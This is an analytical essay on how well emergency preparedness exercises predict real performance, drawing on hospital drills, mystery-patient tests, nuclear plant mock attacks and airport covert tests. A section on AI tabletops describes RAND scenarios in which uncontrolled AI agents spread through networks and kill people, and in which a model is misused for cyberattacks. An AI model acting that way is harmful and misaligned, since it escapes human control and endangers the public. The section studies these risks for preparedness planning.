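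The hardest problem in judging these exercises is that nobody knows how the response would have gone without them. Eric Tolbert, a former head of response at FEMA, believed that the response to Katrina would have gone even worse without Pam. He may well be right, since rescuers used methods from the draft plan, but he was judging a project he had helped to run. It is also unclear how much credit Socrates deserves, because Manchester's hospitals had experienced staff and major trauma centres that trained regularly, and they might have coped well anyway.

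Researchers could reduce these problems by starting from a complete list of exercises, including those that no disaster followed, and recording which of the weaknesses found in each exercise people had fixed a year later. To learn whether the exercises had improved the response, they would also need to study comparable places that had not held an exercise.

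## What research on tabletop exercises shows

Organisations talk through emergencies in tabletop exercises much more often than they rehearse them in live ones. Under the rules that Skryabina and colleagues described in 2020, English hospitals had to hold a tabletop exercise every year but a major live exercise only once every three years. A tabletop takes a room and a few hours, or at most a couple of days, and no ward has to close. If it improved readiness as much as a live exercise does, hospitals could prepare equally well with less time and disruption. Researchers have studied tabletops for about twenty years, mostly by asking participants what they thought of the exercise and testing what they knew afterwards.

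### From scenario to after-action report

In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) advise planners to choose one main aim for an exercise, because aims can conflict. For example, staff may learn more if a facilitator helps them past a difficulty, but then the exercise won't show how they would cope alone. But most of the exercises in the review had several aims.

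Dausey and Moore (2014) describe a typical format in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. Between 2006 and 2008 they helped run 12 exercises on pandemic influenza, with 558 participants from 14 countries in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and East Africa. A facilitator presented the pandemic at different stages and asked officials what they would do. The group discussed each topic, such as disease surveillance or communications, for 30 to 90 minutes and had to make concrete decisions before moving on. At the end, participants judged their own response and filled in a form, and the organisers wrote an after-action report.

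In many tabletops, the facilitator also sends new information at set times in messages called injects. An inject may report more casualties or the loss of an ambulance. Some organisers hold two debriefings, one right after the exercise to collect first reactions and another a few weeks later, when people have had time to think.

It is hard to judge from a tabletop exercise how quickly people can respond, because they describe their actions without carrying them out. A pharmacist might say that the hospital could gather its crisis team in ten minutes, and the facilitator would move on without anyone making a call. When four Swiss hospital pharmacies acted out a disaster, gathering the team took 23 minutes the first time, according to *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*. Skill and equipment are just as hard to judge from a discussion. A nurse may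 describe perfectly how to put on a protective suit and still get it wrong, and talking about a generator doesn't test whether it starts.

Half an hour of discussion in a tabletop exercise may represent a week of the emergency. Organisers also deliberately keep the pressure low so that people can think and learn. Skryabina and colleagues cite research in which live exercises exposed many errors that discussions and normal work had missed.

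Some tabletops measure speed. In one American study, 107 ambulance workers sorted 25 imaginary children from a bus crash by how urgently they needed treatment, and each set of patients took between 4 and 11 minutes. This is a reasonable test because sorting patients depends largely on judgement, although real patients are harder to sort than written descriptions. A tabletop for senior officials is also fairly realistic in one respect, because they would spend much of a real crisis talking around a table.

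### What the reviews found

In 2017, Skryabina and other researchers reviewed 86 studies of all kinds of emergency exercises for health workers. About three-quarters of the studies were American. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency plans and felt more competent and confident. The reviewers could not tell whether these gains lasted or led to better responses, because few studies had looked at real emergencies or at participants' work long after an exercise.

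Chambers and colleagues wanted to know how to design better exercises, so they excluded studies that reported only outcomes. Of the 15 studies that remained, ten described a single exercise, and many of the conclusions were the organisers' own reflections. Only six gave enough detail to satisfy more than half of the items on a quality checklist. Ghanawi's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* summarises a more favourable review of 29 articles. That review found that exercises are an excellent tool for improving planning and response, but that exercise programmes needed more rigorous evaluation.

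*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, published since 2016, of tabletop exercises about events with many casualties. A study could measure more than one kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Studies (of 13) | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 | Ratings of satisfaction and usefulness |
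| Learning | 10 | Knowledge tests, ratings of confidence and competence |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 | Scores for triage speed, accuracy or teamwork |
| Later behaviour at work | 2 | Accounts of a real response, new roles that people took on |
| Results for the organisation | 3 | Preparedness measures, changes to procedures, a real response |

These counts overstate the evidence on behaviour and results. Prashanth and colleagues count the study of Manchester's hospitals under both, but the scenario they list is from the live exercise, Socrates, not the tabletop, Elsa. The other study of behaviour followed 16 doctors through a Swedish postgraduate course. Some later became preparedness coordinators or began training as instructors, but that does not show that anyone responded better to a disaster. The remaining study of results tracked hospital preparedness for two years after an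 exercise about a school bus crash, but it was descriptive. None of the 13 studies therefore shows that a tabletop alone improved a real response.

Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial. It involved 83 paramedic students in Thailand and a 40-minute exercise, and the last measurement was a knowledge test a week later. Skills that go unused for years may fade before a disaster, so a one-week follow-up provides little evidence of readiness.

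### Knowledge, plans and performance

Many studies have examined whether tabletop exercises increase knowledge and confidence, and most suggest that they do. For example, *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* (2026) describes training in which 78 hospital staff, administrators and community health workers in India attended lectures and then moved miniature figures around a model disaster. All three groups scored higher on a preparedness questionnaire afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so the lectures alone might have raised the scores.

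There is also a fair amount of evidence that exercises reveal faults in plans. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues, 2010) found that common faults included unclear leadership, weak communication of risks, limited laboratory capacity and poor planning for a surge of patients. In Dausey and Moore's study, however, participants generally rated exercises lowest on identifying important gaps in preparedness. The share who agreed that an exercise had done so ranged from 50% in China to 77% in Laos, while between 82% and 100% planned to use what they had learned.

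Dausey and Moore suggest several reasons: discussions do not test operations directly, people disagree about which gaps matter, and there is little time. In some countries, officials may also have felt uncomfortable pointing out their government's weaknesses. An exercise within one country can have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Chambers and colleagues cite organisers who found that some people are less willing to make mistakes in front of certain colleagues, so they seated people with similar levels of responsibility together.

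A discussion can reveal a gap that someone in the room already knows about, or one that shows up when two people give conflicting answers. It is much less likely to reveal a gap that nobody has noticed. Before Duncan arrived at the hospital in Dallas, staff in a tabletop exercise would probably all have agreed that the nurse tells the physician about a patient's travel.

Fewer studies have tested performance. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, scored hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than those with fewer. Hospital size, teaching status and staff experience in years made no clear difference, so they are less likely to explain the result. But hospitals chose how often to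 exercise, and those that exercised most may have been better prepared to begin with. The test was also a tabletop, so the higher scores may only show that these hospitals were better at tabletops.

Live exercises at four Swiss pharmacies offer a comparison with tabletop exercises. Each pharmacy held two, at least four months apart and with different scenarios. On average, staff completed 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and the time to gather the crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The study was small and had no control group, and staff knew better what to expect the second time. Even so, the researchers measured a response that a hospital would need in a disaster, and they found a delay in gathering the crisis team that staff could then reduce.

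The evidence on whether tabletops help in real emergencies consists mainly of participants' opinions. Dausey and Moore report that participants from countries that had exercised together believed this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. They may be right, particularly about knowing whom to call in a neighbouring country, but having spent two days on an exercise may bias officials in its favour.

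### Do exercises create false confidence?

An exercise creates false confidence if it raises people's belief in their readiness more than their actual readiness. Most studies measure only the belief. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants in a pandemic tabletop agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". Nobody tested whether they were better prepared. Some optimism is likely, because participants give such answers after a day spent with helpful colleagues on a problem that the organisers designed to fit the time.

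The errors that only live exercises reveal are a stronger reason for concern. Staff may discuss a procedure in a tabletop and leave satisfied with it, even though a live exercise would show that it fails. This could happen often without appearing in the research, because most organisations do not follow a tabletop with a live exercise of the same procedure.

Other evidence suggests that exercises don't give participants false confidence. Agboola and colleagues' results suggest that hospitals which exercise often have some reason to be confident, at least about their decisions. Many participants also notice what an exercise has failed to do, as the low ratings for identifying gaps show. After the same pandemic tabletop in Lebanon, participants asked for more concrete plans and further exercises. One country in Dausey and Moore's study had no previous experience of exercises but organised numerous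 local ones after taking part. Its health officials said the first exercises had motivated them, so they are unlikely to have thought their preparations were complete.

In the Swiss study, three of the four pharmacies wrote a disaster plan after the first live exercise, and the fourth improved the one it had. This is the reverse of the order in the substitution claim. All four then did better in the second exercise. Writing a plan didn't stop them from improving, but they knew that another exercise was coming, which gave them a reason to keep working.

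To find out whether tabletops improve performance or only confidence, researchers could measure both in the same people. For example, they could have a random half of 40 clinics hold a tabletop, ask staff at all 40 how long they would take to isolate an infectious patient, and then time them in an unannounced test. If the tabletop group predicted 5 minutes and took 15, while the others predicted 10 and also took 15, the exercise would have made people more confident but no faster. If the tabletop group predicted 5 minutes and took 5, its confidence would be justified. Existing studies do not show how common either result is.

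### Whether anyone carries out the recommendations

When a tabletop exercise finds a real fault, readiness improves only if somebody corrects it. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*, a review of large national exercises, counts them as effective only if this happens. Skryabina and colleagues found little evidence that health systems improve their preparedness after exercises or real events. Because the same lessons keep appearing, they infer that organisations often fail to act on them. This is reasonable, but a lesson may also recur because people fixed only part of the problem, or fixed it and lost the improvement when staff left.

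*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 Iranian health managers who had run exercises. They described leaders who treated drills as a performance, exercises that nobody evaluated or followed with a plan for corrections, and new managers who had learned nothing from their predecessors. The sample is small, and the managers were describing other people's failings as well as their own, but some of these problems also appear in the British record. In Dausey and Moore's follow-up interviews in 2013, health officials said the main obstacles to further exercises were a lack of money and weak support from leaders.

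Some organisers try to prevent this by making the follow-up part of the exercise. Chambers and colleagues describe rural agencies in the United States that met again after a series of exercises, discussed the lessons and agreed on a regional improvement plan. Such an agreement at least makes someone responsible for each correction, which Exercise Alice did not do.

The share of recommendations an organisation completes is useful but easy to misread. A hospital could complete 90% of its recommendations by updating nine telephone lists and leaving the tenth, a second generator, for another year. Organisations can also count a correction as complete once they have rewritten the plan, whether or not staff can do what it requires. A better record would show how important each fault was and whether a later test found it again.

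### CISA's exercises with AI companies

On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. CISA said more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CyberScoop (2024) reported that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department also took part, and that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

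The participants responded to a simulated cyberattack involving a system that used AI. CISA gave no details of the incident at the time, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletops. The exercise was meant to work out how companies and agencies would share information and cooperate. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the agency would use the lessons in a guide, the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA tested a draft at a second exercise, with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

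This was a sensible use of a tabletop. When people from a company and an agency read a draft together, they can discover that each expects the other to make the first call, and the drafters can then correct the draft. The exercise also brought together people who might otherwise have first met during an attack. But four hours split among 50 people is less than five minutes each, which leaves little time to go through anyone's technical procedures.

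CISA's description of the series lists its aims and scenarios but not how well the participants did. Even a full account would not answer the main questions about readiness. A company's representative can say in a meeting that the company would tell the government about a breach within hours, but during a real breach its lawyers may want to wait, and its engineers may not yet know what the attacker took. A discussion cannot show whether the company could cut off an intruder or replace a compromised model, or how long either would take.

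### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of tabletops about crises that advanced AI might cause. It published the first report on the series, Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, in October 2025. RAND has run "hundreds" of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which on one common definition means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person.

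The fullest account is Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), which covers four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the committee that advises the US president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

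Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they highly valued being able to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

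Participants thought that the government would struggle to shut down selected systems, and that it had no detailed plan for doing so. They expected to depend on AI companies for expertise and on network owners for information. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the response.

Some of these informed opinions came from people who had held the jobs they were playing, but only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The published list of participants has no category for staff of AI companies, who would be best placed to say how quickly a company could analyse or shut down a model. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response to the AI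 agents might be nearly impossible. That judgement partly reflects the scenario, because RAND's writers had decided how far the agents had already spread.

Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, has called the sessions a "growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy". That is a fair claim about how people reason in a group. RAND's notetakers recorded what participants discussed, and analysts later listed the capabilities that the discussion implied. The list is a good source of hypotheses about what a government might lack, but the sessions did not test them, because nobody tried to shut anything down.

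#### The reports from 2026

RAND has published two more sets of results this year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI was accidentally released and caused a pandemic, and several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This agrees with the COVID-19 data, in which scores for detecting disease were more closely related to mortality than scores for responding to it.

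*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND's European branch organised with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. In the second half, another organisation released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, so ministers could no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

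Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. The evidence for the delay is unusually strong for a tabletop exercise, because the organisers saw it happen instead of hearing it predicted. Real ministers would have more staff and more than a couple of hours, but they too would have to decide what they were dealing with before they could act.

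Such exercises can also produce more scenarios. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on the future of AI with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and a basis for more detailed planning. Findings like these can help a government choose what to prepare for, but it still has to make the preparations.

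Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of what earlier groups lacked. Future groups might be able to trace the attack quickly, or might get a ready-made playbook to criticise. If RAND assigned groups at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same, it could learn which addition affects officials' decisions most. Finding out whether the government could trace an attack that quickly would require timing investigators as they trace a realistic one.

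## What unannounced drills and inspections find

*Relationship Between Standards of Procedures for Pandemic Flu and Level of Hospital Performance* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) reports the most direct test of whether good documents go with good performance. The researchers graded every general hospital in Israel on its standard operating procedures for pandemic influenza, the written instructions that tell staff what to do. They then compared each grade with the hospital's score in a drill in which staff had to deal with a simulated case of H5N1 bird flu.

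Israeli hospitals with better written procedures generally did better in the drill. The correlation was above 0.7, so the grades for procedures accounted for roughly half of the variation in drill scores. By comparison, having a national emergency plan accounted for about 5% of the variation in COVID-19 mortality between countries. The drill results are strong evidence against the broadest version of the prediction claim, that good documents never predict good responses.

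The two findings are compatible because the researchers in Israel graded how good the procedures were, while the GHS Index mostly records whether a plan exists. Their drill also tested the task the procedures described, whereas COVID-19 deaths depended on many things besides plans.

Performance was most clearly linked to the parts of the procedures on protecting staff and patients, coordinating staff, and keeping the hospital running without overloading it. Adini and colleagues concluded that written instructions were more important for tasks that staff found unfamiliar or thought might endanger them. This is plausible, because a nurse who treats influenza every winter can manage without written instructions, but few nurses have ever admitted a patient with bird flu.

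The study doesn't show that rewriting a hospital's procedures would improve its response. A hospital with a diligent emergency manager will probably have both good documents and well-trained staff, and the drill scores predicted the document grades as well as the grades predicted the scores. The hospital characteristics the researchers checked made little difference to either score, but diligence is hard to measure from a hospital's statistics. The study also doesn't test the substitution claim, since all the hospitals had procedures and nobody measured how much the hospitals trained before and after writing them.

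The same team also scored the hospitals on training and equipment. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of pandemic flu training on ability of medical personnel*, found a correlation of 0.91 between drill performance and how fully a hospital had carried out its training programme. The correlation was 0.61 for the content of the training and 0.36 for the training materials. Staff knowledge had no significant correlation with performance. This is a problem for research on tabletop exercises, which often relies on knowledge tests to show that an exercise worked.

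Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2009), in *Relationship between equipment and infrastructure for pandemic influenza and performance*, found a medium correlation between the overall equipment scores of the 24 hospitals and their drill scores. Hospitals that stockpiled antiviral drugs did better, but those with more protective equipment did not. This doesn't show that masks are useless, because every hospital scored at least 67% for equipment overall, and if nearly all of them had enough masks, the supply of masks could not explain why some did better than others.

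### Mystery patients in New York

New York's health department has sent actors into emergency departments since the Ebola outbreak of 2014. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 of these "mystery patient" drills, held between December 2015 and May 2016. The department invited 50 hospitals, and 49 agreed.

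In each drill, an actor walked in and reported a recent fever. Some also reported respiratory symptoms and travel to the Middle East, which suggested MERS. Others reported travel to Europe and wore make-up that looked like a measles rash. An evaluator came in separately and sat in the department with a watch and a checklist. At most two hospital employees knew about the drill. The hospital passed if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them, and failed if the patient waited more than 30 minutes for an initial assessment.

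Staff passed 74 of the 95 drills (78%). The median time from arrival to masking was 1.5 minutes, and from arrival to isolation 8.5 minutes, but the slowest cases took 47 and 57 minutes. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands.

Nineteen of the 49 hospitals (39%) failed at least one drill, but this is not evidence that some hospitals were much worse than others. Each hospital had about two drills, and if every hospital had the same 78% chance of passing each one, we would expect 39% (1 − 0.78²) to fail at least once. A hospital's result may have depended largely on who was at the front desk that day, in which case most hospitals had a procedure that worked on some shifts and not on others.

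Whether staff asked about travel was the best predictor of a pass. They masked and isolated the patient in 88% of the drills in which they asked, compared with 3 of the 14 (21%) in which they didn't. Asking probably helped, because the answer gave staff the fact they needed. But staff who remember to ask may also be more careful in general, which could account for some of the difference.

### A success rate of 98%

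In the same period, actors visited 41 of the city's community health centres, which provide primary care. Ali and Williams (2019), in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, report that staff successfully screened the patient in 49 of 50 drills. Small clinics appear to have done far better than large hospitals.

Much of the difference comes from what counted as success. A clinic succeeded at screening if staff gave the patient a mask or referred the patient to the medical team because of a possible infection. A hospital had to both provide a mask and isolate the patient. Clinics isolated the patient in 47 of 50 drills. Mask use was also recorded in 47 drills, and staff gave the patient a mask in 38 of them. If clinics had needed to do both, they would have succeeded in at most 81% of the drills with a mask record, close to the hospitals'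 78%. Evaluators judged that clinics screened the patient without difficulty in 70% of drills and isolated them without difficulty in 58%.

The clinics also had some advantages. They volunteered, chose whether the patient would feign a flu-like illness or measles, and in most cases received $1,000 for emergency supplies. If the patient had waited 15 minutes, an insider told the front desk to call the patient, without revealing the drill.

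Primary care clinics sometimes do badly in drills. Ali and Williams cite eight drills in Catalonia in 2007 in which actors pretended to have bird flu. No clinic gave the patient a mask or reported the case to the health department.

The New York clinics held their drills in three rounds, so the study also provides some evidence on whether drills improve performance. About 95% of participants agreed that the drill had made them better prepared, but among the 13 clinic networks that took part more than once, neither the speed nor the quality of screening and isolation changed significantly. Participants may have been too optimistic, or the study may have been too small to detect an improvement. Improvement may also have been unlikely, because the organisers preferred to visit a different clinic in the network each time. Staff at the second clinic would have improved only if colleagues at the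 first had passed on what they learned.

### Questions from earlier outbreaks

In the drills of January to June 2026, actors played patients who had caught bird flu from a sick duck in Central Park, so staff could not identify the disease by asking about travel. Kyaw and colleagues found that staff screened for symptoms in 93% of the 73 drills and asked about travel in 80%. Staff asked about contact with sick or dead animals at the initial assessment in only seven drills (10%).

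Clinicians asked about animals more often, in about 61% of the consultations with a record. By then the patient had typically been in the building for half an hour. If nobody asked, the actor was supposed to tell the clinician about the duck. Even so, staff identified the patient as being at risk of bird flu in only 45 of 71 drills.

Hospitals have good reason to ask about travel. When Thomas Eric Duncan arrived with Ebola in Dallas, the physician did not know his travel history, and in 2015–16 asking about travel was associated with far better results. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that screening procedures developed for diseases that travellers bring home may not yet suit one that people can catch from local animals.

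In the earlier drills, staff also relied on cues that would have worked for a different disease. In the measles scenario, some hospital staff were unsure whether a trip to Europe counted as a risk. At the health centres, staff gave masks to 93% of patients with a flu-like illness but only 59% of those with signs of measles, who had a rash and no cough. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, but a receptionist who gives masks only to people who cough would miss these patients.

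Front desks have good reason not to ask about everything. Very few patients have handled a dying duck, and a longer list of questions takes time and may make staff less careful with each one. Masking anyone with a cough and a fever is a sensible general rule, and it protected people in most of the 2026 drills. Staff gave a mask to 82% of the patients, usually without knowing about the bird.

Failing to ask the question had more effect on what happened next. Most clinicians wore a mask (81%) and gloves (79%), as they might for ordinary influenza, but few wore eye protection (28%) or a gown (32%). Staff notified the facility's infection-control team, or planned to, in 55% of drills. A clinician who thinks a patient has seasonal influenza has little reason to do more, and some of the drills took place in winter, when influenza was circulating. General precautions can therefore give staff more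 time to recognise an unfamiliar disease, but they don't remove the need to recognise it.

### Why 78% and 60% are not a trend

Staff masked and isolated the patient in 60% of the 2026 drills, compared with 78% ten years earlier. The two series differ in several ways, so the lower figure may not mean that New York's readiness has declined.

| | Hospitals, 2015–16 | Health centres, 2015–16 | Mixed facilities, 2026 |
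|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 95 at 49 emergency departments | 50 at 41 clinics | 73 at 69 emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres |
| Scenario | MERS or measles after travel | Flu-like illness or measles | Bird flu without travel |
| Participants | 49 of the 50 invited | Volunteers, first come, first served | Volunteers from an unknown number invited |
| Success | Mask and isolation | Mask or referral to the medical team | Mask and isolation |
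| Success rate | 78% | 98% | 60% |
| Patient received a mask | 88% | 81% | 82% |
| Patient isolated | 80% | 94% | 71% |

The newer drills included places that the older ones left out, and about three in ten took place outside New York City. Counting only emergency departments removes the first difference but makes the decline larger. Emergency departments passed 23 of 42 drills (55%) in 2026, and a decline that large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

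Nearly all of the gap comes from isolation. Emergency departments gave masks to 86% of patients in 2026, about the same share as before, but isolated only 57%, down from 80%. Staff put 14 of the 42 patients in curtained cubicles and six in hallways. The departments may have had too few free rooms, or staff may have seen no reason to isolate a patient who had not travelled. Urgent care centres gave out masks less often than emergency departments but put all 12 of their patients in private rooms, probably because they examine everyone in one anyway.

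The scoring rules also changed in a way that should have made the later drills easier to pass. In 2015–16, a hospital failed if the patient waited more than 30 minutes for an initial assessment. The later drills could last two hours, and a hospital passed if it isolated the patient at any point. Repeating the MERS scenario at the same hospitals would show whether they had become worse or had only faced a harder case.

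### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants to test their defenses. Before September 2001, each plant had one of these "force-on-force" inspections about every eight years. The interval is now three years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

The NRC tells a nuclear plant about force-on-force inspections in advance, for safety and because the plant needs two sets of guards, one to take part and one to go on protecting the site. It withholds the schedule only from the public, as NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains.

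Inspectors spend the first week touring the site, reading its written strategy and holding tabletop drills to look for weak points. They then design mock attacks, with advice from serving members of US special forces. Over the next two weeks, the plant can object to parts of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or beyond the level of threat that the rules require it to resist. A specially trained team then carries out the attacks with laser equipment and blank ammunition, trying to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor's core or its spent fuel.

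In 2025 the NRC held 33 of these exercises, including some at a facility that processes nuclear fuel. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises.

After a failure, the plant may need immediate temporary protection while it works on a permanent fix. Inspectors also rate how serious the fault was. All eight ineffective exercises since 2018 led to a rating of very low security significance, the mildest of four grades, which requires no further action by the regulator once the plant has corrected the fault. These ratings are surprising because the mock attackers in an ineffective exercise typically "destroy" all their targets. The ratings may be reasonable, since a small mistake can decide a mock battle, but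 outsiders cannot check because the NRC keeps the details secret.

A 2026 NRC staff paper states that force-on-force exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans or other programmatic documents", even after two decades of improvement. The exercises have also led to advice for guards on how to move and identify targets without shooting one another. In 2025, the agency's inspectors had no findings from 53 reviews of changes to plants' security plans and five findings from 18 force-on-force inspections. This comparison is only suggestive, because a change to a plan is a much smaller thing to inspect than a plant's whole defence.

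In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry, recommended that plants lead the exercises instead of the NRC. The NRC, under a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens, plans to switch after 2028 to observing a single exercise run by the plant. Plants know their own weak points, and a plant that looks for faults in order to correct them may find more than a visitor would. But the staff paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking force, standard equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. None of them applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. Unless the agency adds new protections, a plant will have the knowledge and the motive to choose an attack it can defeat.

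### Covert tests at airports

Screeners at American airports get no official warning of a covert test. Undercover testers pose as passengers and try to carry guns or fake bombs past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff. In 2015 they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at dozens of airports, according to results leaked to ABC News and reported by Fortune (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

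These testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department. The inspector general told Congress that the testers had no special training, according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. The department reassigned TSA's acting head, and TSA retrained its staff. Two years later, TSA still failed more than half the tests in another undercover round. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*).

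The figures don't show whether airports or nuclear plants are better at stopping a real attacker, because the tests are so different. Guards at the nuclear plants, who failed in two of 33 exercises, know which week the mock attack will come. Airport screeners, whose results look far worse, have to notice one hidden object among thousands of bags on an ordinary day.

TSA also runs its own covert tests, and screeners did better on these. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA had found some of its own pass rates unreliable. When an outside contractor ran the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran them. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. Some used government employees from other agencies, whose appearance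 or manner might also have given them away.

TSA's headquarters treated the tests' recommendations as optional for local managers and did not track whether anyone followed them. Zenko argues that a test whose results are ignored can be far worse than no test. That may be too strong, but a testing programme could reassure senior officials in the same way as a written plan, especially if they hear that tests take place but not what the tests find.

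TSA redesigned its tests in 2016. For a 2019 report, GAO compared results from airport staff and headquarters staff who had carried out the same tests, about 12,000 of them in the 2017 financial year alone. It concluded that the quality of the airport-run tests was still a problem and that TSA had made only limited efforts to correct the weaknesses found. The department classifies the detection rates, so the public cannot see them.

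Keeping test results secret makes sense because a list of what screeners miss would help a terrorist, but it can also prevent the weaknesses from being fixed. In 2025 the inspector general's testers found serious weaknesses, and investigators questioned whether the scanners were good enough for a new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. TSA should have responded within 90 days of the final report, which came out on 1 November, but it had not done so by early March. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had told lawmakers that the department had already carried out all the recommendations, but the inspector general said his office had received no evidence of this.

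### What can distort the results

Mystery patients and covert testers see staff at work on an ordinary shift and can find faults that nobody would think to mention in a meeting. Their results can still be misleading, usually by making staff look better prepared than they are.

Hospitals that agree to a surprise test are probably more confident, or more interested in infection control, than those that decline, so their results may overstate how ready hospitals are in general. This hardly matters when 49 of 50 hospitals accept. It could matter a great deal in the 2026 drills, because the organisers advertised in newsletters and meetings and do not know how many facilities they reached. The true success rate across the region may well be below 60%. The Israeli study avoided this problem by including every general hospital.

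Word of a test can also leak beforehand. A message on an internal TSA network once gave details about the inspector general's testers, including that they travelled as a couple and that the woman did not look like the photograph on her identity card. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests were compromised, according to Defense Daily. A hospital drill can leak if one of the one or two employees who help to arrange it mentions it to a friend at the front desk.

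If staff know about a test in advance, a pass shows only that they can do the task when they expect it. Staff who fail despite the warning would probably have failed without it too. The two ineffective exercises at nuclear facilities in 2025 are therefore more informative than the 30 effective ones. In a truly unannounced drill, a pass is more informative than a failure, because it is good evidence that staff can cope on a normal day, while a failure may reflect an unusually busy one.

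A pass can overstate a hospital's readiness when the criteria are narrow. In the New York drills, a hospital could pass even if the clinician wore no gown and nobody called the infection-control team. The drills also ended soon after the first medical evaluation. A mystery patient in Dallas could have shown whether nurses passed on a patient's travel history, but not whether they could treat an Ebola patient without catching the virus. A drill with one actor also can't show what a hospital would do with 50 patients.

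Finally, hospitals can train for the test. If a health department always sends an actor posing as a traveller just back from the Middle East, hospitals will learn to look for travellers, and their scores will rise faster than their readiness for anything else. Some of this learning is useful, because it would help a real traveller with MERS. The bird flu scenario showed how far the skill extended, but only because the scenario was new. Each new scenario, however, makes it harder to compare one year with the next. A health department could address this by using the same MERS scenario in half of its drills every year and an unfamiliar disease in the other half, assigning hospitals at random and not telling them which to expect.

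## What AI companies' safety documents say about emergency response

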